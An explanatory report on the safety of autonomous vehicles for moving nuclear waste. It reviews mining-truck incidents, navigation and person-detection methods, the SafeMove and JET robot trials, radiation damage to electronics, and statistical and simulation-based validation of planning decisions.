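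Converting the radiation dose into a predicted risk of death allows a comparison with this danger. If risk is proportional to dose, the University of Glasgow's figure of 1 in 1,300 a year at 20 mSv means that saving 10 person-mSv a year would prevent about one death in 2,600 years. At 250 transfers a year, one extra fatal collision in 650,000 journeys would cancel that benefit, while a vehicle that prevented fatal collisions at the same rate would double it.

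The two sides of this comparison need very different amounts of evidence. If about 82 representative journeys ended without a recovery, the site could be 95 per cent confident that recoveries would affect fewer than 3.6 per cent of journeys. Showing with the same confidence that fatal collisions happen on fewer than one in 650,000 journeys would take nearly two million journeys without one. No nuclear site will make that many, so a site has to judge this risk from the vehicle's design and from what has gone wrong in other industries.

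### What went wrong in the mines

Some of the most detailed public accounts of driverless vehicle failures come from mining. Fortescue, an Australian iron-ore company, has run driverless trucks since 2012, and regulators have investigated several kinds of failure. The trucks travel much faster than a vehicle is likely to inside a waste store, so the same causes may have different consequences there.

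#### A road that existed only in the software

*Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, from the regulator WorkSafe Western Australia, describes a night-shift collision at an open-pit mine between a driverless truck and a water cart with a driver. A control-room operator had directed the truck to turn right at an intersection and loop round to an excavator while the water cart was coming the other way. The intersection existed in the control system, but nobody had marked it on the ground.

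The truck detected the cart in its path but was travelling at about 40 km/h and could not respond in time. The cart's driver tried to swerve and suffered minor injuries in the collision. The cart had a display for tracking the truck's path, but the driver was not fully aware of where the truck was about to go. WorkSafe WA blamed inadequate procedures for planning and assigning roads in the control system.

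A slow nuclear transporter would have a better chance of stopping in time. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so with the same brakes a vehicle at 5 km/h needs a sixty-fourth of the distance it would need at 40 km/h. But the routes in its software could just as easily differ from those marked on the ground. Sellafield has unmarked crossroads, and its engineers could release a new route before anyone puts up a sign or tells the other drivers.

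#### People entering the route

Vehicles with drivers also hit people who enter the wrong area, so putting a driver back in the cab does not fully solve poor access control. In WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 214*, supervisors in a light vehicle entered a single-lane controlled area without following the entry procedure. They had seen an empty haul truck leave and assumed the way was clear. As they were driving out, a loaded truck, apparently one with a driver, collided with them at about 20 km/h.

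At the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales, a semi-autonomous machine shunted an excavator, trapping its driver. Rescuers got the driver out uninjured. Mining Monthly reported that the state regulator had worked with mine operators, manufacturers and worker representatives to identify several safety improvements.

This cause would also apply at a nuclear site, but much more in some places than in others. A locked store with interlocked doors can keep almost everyone out while a vehicle moves. On a shared site road, contractors and visitors will come and go, and some will misjudge whether the last vehicle has passed.

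Factories mix vehicles and pedestrians more closely. Neto (2022), in *Towards the industrialized AGVS with stringent safety requirements for the cooperative setting*, designed and tested the safety system for an AGV that serves tyre manufacturing. Scanners monitored protective fields sized to cover the vehicle's braking distance. When the vehicle turns, however, parts of it can sweep sideways into space the scanners don't cover. Neto concluded that engineers need to analyse the vehicle's full range of movements, and also found shortcomings in the existing standards. This engineering study gives no accident rate, but the problem could be serious in a nuclear building with clearances as tight as Darlington's.

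#### Changed ground

Two driverless trucks collided in heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar iron-ore mine in March 2019. According to the regulator's account in AMSJ's *WA regulator examining autonomous truck incident*, an empty truck lost traction and slid into the path of a loaded one. *BHP blames heavy rains for autonomous trucks crash* gives their speeds as 14 and 27 km/h. Nobody was working nearby or hurt.

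This is probably the best evidence here for driverless vehicles. Two heavy trucks hit each other with no one in either cab. With drivers aboard, the same slide could easily have injured someone.

The state's code of practice for autonomous mining dated from 2015. Mining Technology noted that it had no specific guidance on heavy rain, only a general statement about suspending operations "during adverse weather". The regulator issued an improvement notice requiring adequate controls while it investigated, according to Fully Loaded. The regulator also stressed that people in control rooms on site and in Perth still ran these systems, and that they had to be competent and check local conditions. Mining Monthly later reported that WorkSafe was reviewing the code to reflect new legislation and changes in technology.

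Sellafield wants its vehicle to work in all weathers, so the problems of rain and ice would apply there directly. Indoors, the equivalent might be a floor left wet by decontamination or a steel plate over a damaged patch. In either case, someone has to notice the change and decide whether to suspend transfers.

#### Lost communications and a manual override

The most worrying case for a nuclear site is a near miss described in WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286*, in which two stopped trucks drove forward as two operators were about to climb aboard.

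A communications trailer failed and reduced the mine's wireless coverage. Two trucks stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost contact and the control system had put a safety bubble around those vehicles. Both trucks were still connected, but staff believed that they had lost communications and could not restart by themselves. Managers sent the operators to recover them by hand.

Staff then deactivated the disconnected vehicles in the system, one by one. When they deactivated the last one, its safety bubble, which had kept the two trucks waiting, disappeared. Neither truck had detected a person about to board, so both resumed their previous command, sounded two blasts of the horn and moved off. One operator got into a cab and took control, while the other moved clear as the second truck drove past.

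Several safeguards had failed to prevent this. The trucks had lights showing their operating mode, but the operators did not notice them, and to them a waiting truck looked the same as one that was safe to approach. Staff could override functions the designers had intended as critical safety controls. Earlier communication faults may also have made the problem seem routine.

*Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) recommends defining the states in which people may approach a truck and making those states recognisable in the field. It also recommends assessing the risks wherever staff can override safety controls, providing reliable communication networks, and considering moving the trucks by remote control.

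Almost all of this would carry over to nuclear facilities. Thick shielding walls weaken radio signals, and a vehicle waiting for a shield door may look broken down. Radiation could add pressure to hurry, because the longer a recovery team spends confirming the vehicle's state, the more dose it receives. The team may also be out of practice if its members drive only when something has gone wrong.

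#### Maintenance

These mining cases provide less evidence about maintenance of the trucks themselves. The failed trailer shows that a fault in equipment away from the vehicle, such as a supporting network, can send people towards machines that can still move. Repairs can also be dangerous in themselves, as the falling crane ropes at Sellafield showed, and driverless vehicles would add batteries, scanners and radio masts that need repair. Store operators could limit the extra risk by moving the vehicle to a clean bay before anyone works on it, if the vehicle can still get there.

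### Does removing the driver remove the risk?

After a haul-truck incident in Queensland, a BHP joint venture argued that automation had become more urgent. AMSJ quoted the company's James Palmer as saying that autonomous haulage would help improve safety and productivity. The Jimblebar collision supports part of that claim, since it put no driver at risk. But the person injured in the water-cart collision was driving another vehicle, and the people nearly hurt in the boarding incident were there only because driverless trucks had stopped.

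Fortescue said in early 2019 that its driverless trucks had safely travelled more than 24.7 million km since 2012. Lincoln Daily News' *Australian miner Fortescue says two driverless trucks involved in low-speed incident* reported the figure after one of the trucks had apparently reversed into a stationary one. That distance makes a very high rate of serious accidents unlikely. But the company did not give a comparable figure for trucks with drivers, and the total does not show how many near misses happened during recoveries.

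A better test would compare injuries to drivers, pedestrians, mechanics, recovery crews and people in other vehicles before and after automation at the same site. It would also need to count injuries per tonne moved or per transfer, because a site that automates may run more journeys. Sellafield plans to move from monthly to daily transfers, which would raise the yearly risk to bystanders about thirtyfold if the risk per journey stayed the same.

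An empty cab can also delay the discovery of a fault. The fire that first closed the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in 2014 started around the brakes and wheel of a salt truck. A driver might smell smoke or feel a brake dragging, but a driverless vehicle needs sensors to detect these signs and a way to raise the alarm. A fire in a driverless truck would still endanger anyone underground.

Keeping people away can also let other hazards grow. The repository's mine deteriorates constantly, so workers have to keep renewing the bolts that hold the rock in place. Voyles and colleagues report that bolting stopped after the drum rupture and resumed in the uncontaminated areas only in November, about nine months later. The roof was probably weaker when workers returned than when they left.

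## How does the vehicle find its way, and what have nuclear trials shown?

A vehicle can follow a line on the floor or a route stored in software. The software route is easier to change, but it is safe only if the vehicle calculates its position correctly. In nuclear trials, a small walking robot has navigated by itself for about two weeks at a time without major intervention. The best-documented software for moving waste packages was used in its published trial to plan routes, but not to drive a vehicle along them.

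### Following a line

The oldest method is a wire buried in the floor. A current in the wire creates a changing magnetic field, which two coils under the vehicle pick up. When the vehicle drifts sideways, the voltages in the coils differ, and the controller steers to equalise them. In their assessment for the ITER fusion reactor, Vale and colleagues put the accuracy at about 3 mm. The vehicle brakes when it no longer detects the field, so control-room staff can stop it by switching off the current, even if the radio link has failed. They can also check the wire for breaks before each journey.

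A painted line is much easier to change. The vehicle follows it using cameras about 10 cm above the floor, but dirt can obscure the line, wheels wear it away, and nobody can switch it off in an emergency. Magnetic tape works through dirt, although it also wears and makes junctions harder to handle.

A plain line only shows how far the vehicle has strayed to one side. The vehicle also needs markers, such as radio tags in the floor or QR codes on tape, to find out how far along the line it is. If it missed a marker, it could turn at the wrong junction, so the ITER assessment calls for an emergency stop when an expected tag does not appear.

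### Finding a position with lasers

A vehicle that navigates by reflectors does not need a line to follow. Its laser scanner measures the directions of reflective markers at known points on the walls, and the computer uses those directions to calculate the vehicle's position to within about 2 cm, ten times a second. The method can go wrong if the load hides a marker or the scanner picks up another shiny surface.

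Engineers can also reverse the arrangement, putting scanners on the walls and markers on the vehicle. On the lowest level of ITER's reactor building, four scanners would cover about 85 per cent of the area. Eighteen would cover 99 per cent, and five of them would detect the vehicle wherever it was. The scanners could also locate a rescue vehicle that had to leave the normal route.

The table compares the main options using Vale and colleagues' figures for ITER, where radiation-sensitive parts should last 2,000 hours.

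| Guidance | Accuracy | How to change a route | Life under radiation | If guidance fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buried wire | 3 mm | Cut a new slot in the floor | Wire and antennas probably last 2,000 hours | Vehicle stops when the field disappears |
| Painted line | Good, but no figure | Send people in to repaint it | Line unaffected; cameras need replacing | Vehicle stops if it strays too far |
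| Lasers on the vehicle, reflectors on the walls | 2 cm | Edit the software | About 100 hours | Needs a separate stop function |
| Lasers on the walls, reflectors on the vehicle | 2 cm | Edit the software | About 100 hours, but quick to replace | Needs a stop command by radio |
| Motion-capture cameras | Under 1 mm | Edit the software | Cameras are sensitive and hard to shield | Needs a separate stop function |

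Motion capture uses a network of fixed cameras to track markers on the vehicle. It is the most accurate method, but it would need 40 to 50 cameras on each floor, and people would have to carry markers around the building to calibrate the cameras.

Vale and colleagues scored seven combinations, each with a primary system for routine journeys and a secondary one that could also support rescues. Technical feasibility counted for 40 per cent of the score, robustness for 30 per cent, and cost, ease of replacement and use of off-the-shelf parts for 10 per cent each. A combination of wire and painted lines, backed by wall lasers, came first with 311 points out of 400. Wire backed by wall lasers tied for second, on 303 points, with a design that had lasers on both the vehicle and the walls.

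This ranking is weak evidence that floor guidance is better overall, because the scores are engineers' judgements and the gap is small. Moving ten percentage points of weight from technical feasibility to cost would put the all-laser design ahead by 313 to 305.

The better argument for the winning design is that it combines different technologies. A wire and a laser are unlikely to fail in the same way at the same time, so the vehicle can stop if their readings conflict. It would then swivel its antennas to search for the wire. If it could not find it, a person would take over, using the position from the wall lasers.

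The assessment also suggests that engineers paint the routes first and test them before the building becomes radioactive, when mistakes are easy to correct. They would bury the wire only after settling the routes, then repaint the line on top.

### Matching scans to a stored map

SafeMove, the system from AtkinsRéalis and the Oxford Robotics Institute, is designed to work without lines or reflectors. A 1.5 kg box on the vehicle's roof rack holds a lidar, three fisheye cameras, a small PC and an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation. The system does not use GPS, which is often unavailable inside thick-walled buildings.

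Someone first drives the vehicle around the site while the software joins successive lidar sweeps into a three-dimensional map. Small errors build up, so the end of a loop may not meet its start. When the software recognises a place from earlier in the drive, it adjusts the whole path to close the gap. If it mistakes one place for another that looks similar, it could distort a large part of the map. A correct map can go out of date, but *SafeMove* shows how staff can extend one by merging later drives, with examples built from one, three and six sessions.

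Once it has a map, the software finds its position by looking for the best fit between the latest scan and the stored points. It uses a method called iterative closest point, which pairs each scanned point with the nearest point on the map. In its basic form, the method then chooses the movement that makes this sum as small as possible:

sum over all pairs of |R·p + t − q|²

Here p is a scanned point, q is its partner on the map, R is a rotation and t is a shift. The software pairs the points again after each rotation and shift, and repeats this until the fit stops improving. SafeMove updates its position this way twice a second. At 10 mph, the top speed in its trial, a vehicle travels about 2.2 metres in half a second, so the software also has to track the vehicle's movement between updates.

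The method needs an accurate starting position, which an operator can supply. In a store with identical rows of boxes, if the starting guess is one row out, the software could pair most points with the wrong row. The fit might still look very good, with no obvious sign that the position is wrong. This is probably the most serious mapping error for a waste vehicle, because the software uses the same position to choose the route and to place nearby people on the map.

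SafeMove can also find its position without a starting guess. It stores descriptions of the surroundings at points one to two metres apart and compares live scans with them. After several matches, it treats the vehicle as "locked into the map". Requiring several matches protects against a single false match, but in a repetitive building several false matches might be consistent with one another.

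A site could reduce this risk by adding a few reflectors or floor codes at critical places, such as the approach to a shield door. The vehicle would have to confirm its position at each one before continuing. This would slightly weaken SafeMove's main advantage, that it needs few changes to the building, but it would probably be worth it.

### Choosing a route

SafeMove's planner searches a graph rather than the whole map. The graph is a network of points (nodes) joined by permitted stretches of route (edges). Each edge has a weight, such as its length, and the planner chooses the path with the lowest total weight.

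Suppose a vehicle has to take the shortest route from A to D. The route through B is 100 + 150 = 250 metres, and the route through C is 200 + 120 = 320 metres, so the planner chooses B. If the vehicle reaches B and finds a van blocking the last stretch, the planner temporarily disables that edge of the graph and recalculates. The new route goes back through A and C, a further 420 metres. A long transporter may be unable to turn round at B, so engineers would have to build that limit into the graph.

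This design has a safety advantage because people can decide in advance where the vehicle may go. But the planner treats travel along the graph as safe unless something blocks the way. A permitted edge could become unsafe if the floor weakened or someone parked another package too close to the route, and the lidar might not detect an obstacle in either case.

Staff can edit the graph while the system is running, which is convenient but could create the same kind of mismatch between software and ground that led to the water-cart collision in Australia. A nuclear site would need to check each new edge on foot before letting the vehicle use it.

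Rerouting is not always the right response to a blocked road. Another route makes sense if the obstacle is a parked van, but if it is a barrier around an incident, the alternative might take the waste past the people dealing with it. The published description of SafeMove explains how the system switches off a blocked edge, but not how it would distinguish between these situations. Waiting for a person to approve the new route would be slower, but at one journey a day the delay might matter very little.

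The software can also be set either to continue with the remaining tasks or to abandon the mission when a task fails. Continuing is reasonable for an inspection robot that has missed one photograph, but a vehicle that has failed to unload a waste package could then set off for its next job with the package still aboard.

### Detecting people

SafeMove's scan matching locates the vehicle but does not identify the people and other vehicles around it. A separate program detects them in the camera images, then uses the other sensors to estimate each one's three-dimensional position. A tracking program assigns each person or vehicle a number and follows it from image to image so that the system can predict its movement.

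The developers chose a detector called D-FINE Nano, which scores 42.8 per cent on COCO, a widely used collection of everyday photographs. The two alternatives they list score between 21.3 and 32.8 per cent. The COCO score averages performance across many types of object, so a detector can lose marks for confusing a fork with a knife. It also depends on how tightly the detector draws a box around each object. The score therefore cannot be used to estimate how many workers SafeMove would miss.

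A licensee would need to know how often the system misses someone at the vehicle's stopping distance. The test should include people who are crouching, partly hidden by a flask, or wearing the site's protective clothing. *SafeMove* reports high accuracy in detecting and tracking people and vehicles, but gives no count of missed people.

Detection speed is probably a smaller problem. The detector takes 27 milliseconds per image, during which a vehicle at 10 mph travels about 12 cm. That timing comes from a laptop with a graphics processor, though, and the small PC in SafeMove's box may be slower.

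Tracking can also fail. In the published example, one pedestrian keeps the number 73 throughout the sequence, while another has the number 75 for only part of it. If a person disappears behind a parked lorry, the system may lose track of them and have to restart its prediction when they reappear. A safety-rated scanner that stops the vehicle for any nearby object would not need to recognise the object as a person.

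### What the business-park trial tested

The developers tested SafeMove at Begbroke Business Park in Oxford, on an 800-metre loop of roads, car parks and pedestrian paths, for a total of about 2 km. They mounted the box on an electric vehicle and kept to 5 to 10 mph. Twelve points, labelled A to L, represented the buildings between which a nuclear site might move packages.

A person drove throughout the trial. The software built the map, located the vehicle, detected people and other vehicles, and calculated routes between the labelled points. It never steered, braked or followed a route itself, so the trial could not show what would happen if one of its decisions was wrong.

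Driving by hand was a reasonable way to collect data at an early stage. The trial shows that the system's parts can run on a real vehicle outdoors and that the software can locate the vehicle without GPS. But the paper does not report a measured position error, which the developers could have obtained by comparing the software's position estimates with measurements from a survey instrument. It also does not describe the vehicle carrying a waste package, and a heavy load would change how the vehicle brakes and turns.

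*SafeMove* nevertheless concludes that the demonstrations established the system's "readiness for deployment in nuclear facilities". This claim goes well beyond the evidence. The paper's conclusion also lists connecting the software to the vehicle's controls as future work.

### A hazard table with cost overruns in it

The developers also assessed the hazards of autonomous vehicles at nuclear sites using a method from ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles. They rated each hazard for severity, exposure and controllability, where controllability is how well people could prevent the harm once something had gone wrong.

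| Hazard | Severity | Exposure | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software fault | High | High | Low |
| Hardware malfunction | High | Medium | Medium |
| Cyberattack | High | High | Low |
| Breach of safety regulations | High | Medium | High |
| Spill or leak | Critical | Medium | Low |
| Unauthorised access to sensitive data | High | High | Medium |
| Cost overrun | Low | Medium | High |
| Ethical dilemma | Medium | Low | High |
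| Failure to meet industry standards | Medium | Medium | High |
| Unsuitable roads or signs | High | Medium | Medium |

A cost overrun cannot hurt anyone directly, so it belongs in a project risk register. The rating for data access is also strange, because it has a higher exposure than a hardware malfunction but the same severity. The bigger problem is that the table has no row for hitting a person, calculating the wrong position or stopping halfway through a shield door.

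The row for software faults does not fully cover missed pedestrians, because a vehicle can miss someone without any fault in its software. The detector could run as designed and still fail to recognise a person crouching behind a pallet, and better testing of the code would not remove that hazard.

Controllability is also hard to carry over from road vehicles, where a driver may be able to brake or steer away. The table lists manual override as a response to software faults, but in unattended operation nobody would be watching to use it. The table also lists human drivers as a backup for breakdowns, but keeping them would reduce the staffing benefit, and they would need to stay in practice.

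None of the ten rows leads to an integrity level for a particular function. A more useful row would describe one specific event, such as a loaded vehicle miscalculating its position by one bay and driving into a closed shield door. The engineers could then decide which independent sensor should detect the error, how quickly the vehicle must stop and how reliable the stop must be.

### Twelve weeks with a walking robot

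The evidence on longer autonomous operation comes from a robot that carries no loads. *AutoInspect* (Staniaszek, Flatscher and colleagues, 2024) describes closely related Oxford software running on the same type of sensor box. The researchers mounted the box on Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, which navigated by itself and took photographs and measurements.

The first trial lasted 49 days in 2023 at a robotics test facility in Oxfordshire. The second lasted 35 days in early 2024 at the Joint European Torus (JET), a nearby fusion reactor that had recently stopped operating. The UK Atomic Energy Authority's *Autonomous robot paves the way for future fusion maintenance* calls the JET trial the first use of a fully autonomous robot to inspect the inside of a fusion facility. According to World Nuclear News' *Autonomous robot completes 35-day trial inspecting JET*, the aim was to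 show that such a robot could do part of the maintenance without people making its decisions.

The researchers recorded every intervention, meaning any change a person made to the system. The table leaves out minor ones, such as adding a mission or editing the map.

| | Test facility | JET |
|---|---|---|
| Missions | 84 | 81 |
| Distance walked | 13.6 km | 15 km |
| Time on missions | 13 hours | 19.5 hours |
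| Partial restarts or other serious interventions | 9 | 1 |
| Full restarts | 4 | 5 |
| Longest period without either | 14 days | 15 days |
| Missions per intervention | 6.5 | 13.5 |

Staniaszek and colleagues report an average of 140 hours between these interventions at JET. That average covers all 35 days, including the hours when the robot was parked. Someone had to intervene about once every 3.25 hours of mission time.

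The number of missions is more useful to a transport operator. At one transfer a day, the JET rate would mean an intervention about every two weeks, or on 7.4 per cent of journeys if each affected a different one. In the invented example for radiation dose, recoveries cancelled the benefit when they were needed on 3.6 per cent of journeys. The comparison is pessimistic, because staff may have made many of the JET interventions without going near the robot, and several came from a single bug. But it shows that two weeks between failures would not be good enough for every site.

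At the test facility, people had to correct the robot's position by hand three times. Several interventions there came from a positioning bug that appeared only after the computer had heated up and slowed down over a long period. A short demonstration like the one at Begbroke would probably miss this kind of fault.

At JET, the full restarts had a different cause. The software sometimes shut down when operators reconnected to it, which they did more often than before because construction and maintenance kept changing the schedule. This fault would be particularly awkward for a remotely supervised waste vehicle, because someone checking on the vehicle could disable its navigation.

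None of the failures at JET came from the core navigation software, so the trial is good evidence that mapping and route-following can work for weeks in a real nuclear building. It is much weaker evidence for carrying waste, because the researchers chose Spot partly for its built-in collision avoidance and so did not have to rely on SafeMove's method of detecting people. Spot is also much lighter than a transporter carrying a flask, so it would do less damage if it took a wrong turn.

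AtkinsRéalis's later announcements have mostly concerned robots of this kind. AtkinsRéalis (2025) reported that its staff and Sellafield Ltd had operated a Spot on the site by remote control from outside the boundary, over a secure network. This did not involve autonomous transport. AtkinsRéalis (2026) announced a wider partnership with the Oxford institute in April 2026, which will begin with inspection robots and robotic arms. It said that its robots already used Oxford's navigation software at nuclear sites, including Sellafield. The announcement did not mention SafeMove or vehicles for moving loads, so SafeMove's current state is unclear.

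### How radiation damages sensors and computers

Radiation can also make a working navigation system fail. Engineers measure the dose to equipment in grays (Gy), where one gray is one joule absorbed per kilogram. For gamma rays, one gray to a person's whole body is roughly one sievert, so 100 Gy is about 5,000 times a UK worker's annual limit.

Ordinary laser scanners start to fail at around 100 Gy, according to Jonasson, Kuhlmann and colleagues (2025) in *Radiation Hardened LIDAR Sensor*. In *Radiation tolerance of a small COTS single board computer for mobile robots*, West, Knapp and colleagues (2022) exposed five computers of a type used in nuclear robots to a cobalt-60 source, and all five failed at between 103 and 117 Gy. *Radiation Tolerance Testing Methodology of Robotic Manipulator Prior to Nuclear Waste Handling* describes a robot arm that lasted until 164.55 Gy, when an optical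 encoder failed. Many vehicles also use encoders, to measure how far their wheels have turned.

*Physics-Guided Robotic Radiation Source Localization along Arbitrary Measurement Paths in Unstructured Environments* (2026) cites a test in which a Spot robot received 413 rem of gamma radiation without a system failure. That dose would be enormous for a person, but it is only about 4 Gy.

Radiation damage is a minor concern for a vehicle that carries shielded flasks along a road, but a central one for a vehicle that enters a store of unshielded boxes. Beside a closed flask giving 0.1 mSv an hour, electronics would take about a million hours to accumulate 100 Gy and would wear out long before then. West and colleagues assume 100 mGy an hour for inspecting highly active waste packages in a store, and at that rate electronics would reach 100 Gy in 1,000 hours. Vale and colleagues' estimate of 100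 hours for lasers at ITER implies about 1 Gy an hour.

A transporter built to carry tonnes can easily carry shielding for its computer. West and colleagues assume that a robot spends five hours a day in the store, five days a week. With a safety margin, an unshielded computer could work there for about 30 weeks. They calculate that extending this to a year would take 0.8 kg of tungsten if the radiation came mainly from caesium-137, or 2.2 kg if it came mainly from cobalt-60, which emits more penetrating gamma rays.

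Scanners and cameras are harder to protect because they need a clear view. Jonasson and colleagues say no one had yet produced a portable lidar for areas with high gamma radiation. Ordinary scanners had worked in the past because they were exposed for only minutes or hours, at less than 1 Gy an hour. The researchers built a prototype from parts that should tolerate about 1 million Gy, but it measures distance in only one direction and they had not yet tested it under radiation.

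An operator should not assume that software can still navigate by a camera's images just because they look clear enough to a person. In *Gamma-Induced Image Degradation Analysis of Robot Vision Sensor for Autonomous Inspection*, Khanam, Aslam and colleagues studied a camera under gamma radiation at dose rates of up to 3 Gy a minute. The images became unreliable for calculating the robot's movement but remained good enough for surveillance.

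*Real-Time Avoidance of Ionising Radiation Using Layered Costmaps for Mobile Robots* describes accumulated dose as a primary indicator of a component's health. If staff record the dose each component has accumulated, they can replace parts before they fail. A planner can also choose routes that avoid the strongest radiation, but this helps less when the vehicle is carrying the source, because the radiation travels with it.

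Monitoring the computer's behaviour would probably not give enough warning of a failure. The computers that West and colleagues tested worked normally until they suddenly shut down, because radiation had damaged the circuits that regulate their voltage. Turning them off and on again did not help, although some worked again at a higher input voltage. A vehicle that lost its computer this way would probably stop in the most radioactive part of its route, where workers would receive the highest dose recovering it.

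A sensor that gives wrong readings could be more dangerous than one that stops working. In *Range-Finding Sensor Degradation in Gamma Radiation Environments*, Diggins, Mahadevan and colleagues (2015) exposed three types of distance sensor to gamma rays. The laser sensor failed abruptly at a low dose, which a vehicle could detect and respond to by stopping. The infrared sensor kept working, but its response to distance changed, so a vehicle using it could misjudge the gap to a wall. Its response changed again after a period at room temperature, so a calibration done straight after a journey might be wrong by the next one.

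## How can the vehicle's planning decisions be validated?

Validating a planning decision means showing, with a stated level of confidence, that the vehicle takes the right action often enough throughout its operating domain. Trials on the real route give the most direct evidence, but vehicles on a nuclear site make too few journeys for trials alone to be enough. Engineers can add simulation, mathematical proof and several other methods, but each has gaps. They have to repeat much of the work when the software or the site changes.

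A complete claim might be that, with 95 per cent confidence, the planner commands a stop at least 999 times in 1,000 when a person is standing on the route within 15 metres, by day or night, on a wet or dry road. This confidence level means a planner with a lower success rate would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing the test.

Defining the right action can be the hardest part of validating a planning decision. A detour past people dealing with an incident would be wrong even if nothing in the software had failed. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for ONR by the safety consultancy Adelard, argues that this problem is inherent in AI, because if designers could state the correct output for every possible input, they could probably write an ordinary program to produce it.

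### How far trials can go

Suppose a vehicle has an unknown probability p of making a wrong decision on each journey. The chance of n clean journeys in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

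| Claim, with 95% confidence | Clean experience needed | Time for one vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 failure in 100 journeys | 300 journeys | 10 months at one a day |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 journeys | 3,000 journeys | Over 8 years at one a day |
| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 journeys | 30,000 journeys | 82 years at one a day |
| Fewer than 1 per million hours | 3 million hours | Over 1,400 years at 2,080 hours a year |

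One failure in 1,000 journeys is a modest target, because at one journey a day it allows a wrong decision about every three years. A single failure during the trial would raise the number of journeys needed from 3,000 to about 4,700, which would take 13 years. Ten vehicles working full time would cut the time in the last row to about 140 years, but no site has that many packages to move.

The calculation also assumes that the journeys are independent and represent the whole operating domain, and that someone notices every failure. For example, three thousand transfers on dry weekday mornings would provide very little evidence of how the vehicle would perform on a wet night.

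Other statistical methods still require many journeys. Bayesian methods combine the trial results with an initial belief about the failure rate, called a prior. If the prior treats all rates as equally likely, the requirement in the second row is still about 3,000 journeys. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative, reduces this to about 1,900, but the reduction comes from the starting assumption, not from evidence about the vehicle. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) compares several such methods for road vehicles and finds that all of them require a prohibitive mileage to support very low fatality rates.

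A site can learn more from its trials by staging difficult situations. A test team that pulled a dummy into the vehicle's path 20 times an hour could run 3,000 tests in 150 hours. The results would apply only to similar incidents of someone stepping in front of the vehicle, not to whole journeys, so the team would have to choose carefully which incidents to stage.

### Choosing the scenarios

The number of situations to test grows quickly as factors are added. Four loads, three speeds, three floor conditions, four kinds of lighting, six types of obstacle and ten places on the route make 8,640 combinations. At 24 a day, a test team would need almost a year to try each one once. A simulator that took a minute for each would finish in six days. The list would still cover only the factors someone had thought of, and it would reduce continuous quantities such as lighting to a few fixed values.

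Road-vehicle engineers have a standard for this work, ISO 21448, which covers harm caused by systems that have no fault but are not good enough for the situation. Under it, engineers test the system in the dangerous situations they know about and search for others.

Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) used language models for this search in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*. Their simulated robot had learned by trial and error, over 15 million training scenarios, to visit numbered tiles in order while avoiding obstacles. One language model invented difficult layouts and a second criticised them. The researchers compared these layouts with two sets of random ones, running 512 layouts from each method 50 times each.

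The robot completed about 80 per cent of runs in random layouts and a smaller share in generated ones. It did badly when obstacles crowded its starting point. It could not detect when it was boxed in, so it either kept trying until time ran out or pushed aside an obstacle, which on a nuclear site might be a waste package.

The generated layouts revealed more failures than the random ones but were less varied. They tended to have obstacles along eight compass directions and to contain the largest number allowed. Hodge and colleagues therefore see random and generated layouts as complementary. The obstacles did not move, so the experiment did not test how the robot responds to a person walking across its path.

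Moving people are harder to simulate. *Vision Language Model-based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes tests in which an AI model generated human behaviour around an industrial robot. The scenarios exposed problems better on some robot routes than on others. A licensee should therefore be wary of a supplier's test results from another building, even for an identical vehicle.

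### What a simulator can prove

Some of the clearest published numbers come from ANYbotics, a Swiss maker of four-legged inspection robots. In *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems*, Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues (2025) started with five simple layouts, such as a narrow corridor and a pair of boxes. A search program then moved, resized and turned the obstacles to bring the robot as close to them as possible. This produced 429 tests aimed at one experimental planner, and the researchers also ran these tests on a newer planner.

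| | Older planner | Newer planner |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 40.3% | 71.2% |
| Halted by the collision safety layer | 42.2% | 7.7% |
| Remainder, mostly or entirely timeouts | 17.5% | 21.1% |

These figures are useful for comparing the two planners, but they are not failure rates for everyday use, because the search program was built to find problems. The newer planner relied much less on the safety layer, but it apparently ran out of time slightly more often. A waste vehicle that behaved the same way would have fewer close calls but perhaps just as many recoveries.

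ANYbotics then used the method on its own planners for six months. All eight engineers surveyed rated it effective at finding unknown failures, but field tests still revealed two new types of failure, which the team then reproduced in simulation. The engineers still worried about noisy sensor data, moving objects and obstacles more irregular than boxes and cylinders.

A simulator needs validating too. A site could run the same few dozen scenarios in the simulator and on the real vehicle, then compare stopping distances, position errors and the scanner's readings from wet floors and polished steel. If the simulated vehicle stops in four metres and the real one takes five, thousands of simulated runs without a failure could be misleading.

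Failures in a simulator are easier to verify than successes. Engineers can check a simulated collision by repeating the situation with the real vehicle and a dummy. But a run without failures is evidence of safety only if the simulator includes whatever could cause the real vehicle to fail. A simulator on a cool office computer, for example, would probably never have shown the walking robot's heat-related positioning bug.

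### Causing faults on purpose

In fault injection, engineers deliberately break or corrupt part of the system and watch how the planner responds. They might cover a scanner, delay its data by half a second, freeze the vehicle's estimated position or load last month's map. Adelard notes that unexpected behaviour is more likely with inputs that are rare in the training data, including those that arise when another component has failed. A planner that drives well when its sensors work properly may therefore behave unexpectedly when one starts to drift.

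Radiation tests provide realistic faults to inject, such as the irradiated infrared sensor's distorted distance readings. Engineers could feed such readings to the planner and check whether it detects a conflict with the other sensors.

Fault injection can only test faults that someone has listed. The number of tests also grows quickly when faults are combined. Thirty faults make 435 pairs, and trying every pair at ten places on the route would take 4,350 tests. It also shows only how the vehicle responds to a fault, not how often that fault will occur.

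### What a proof covers

Formal verification uses mathematics to check everything a model of a system can do, whereas testing checks only a sample. It works best on the planner's explicit rules. Suppose a site's route map has 20 stretches of road, each either open or closed. That makes about a million combinations, few enough for a computer to calculate the planner's route in every one and confirm that none enters a forbidden area.

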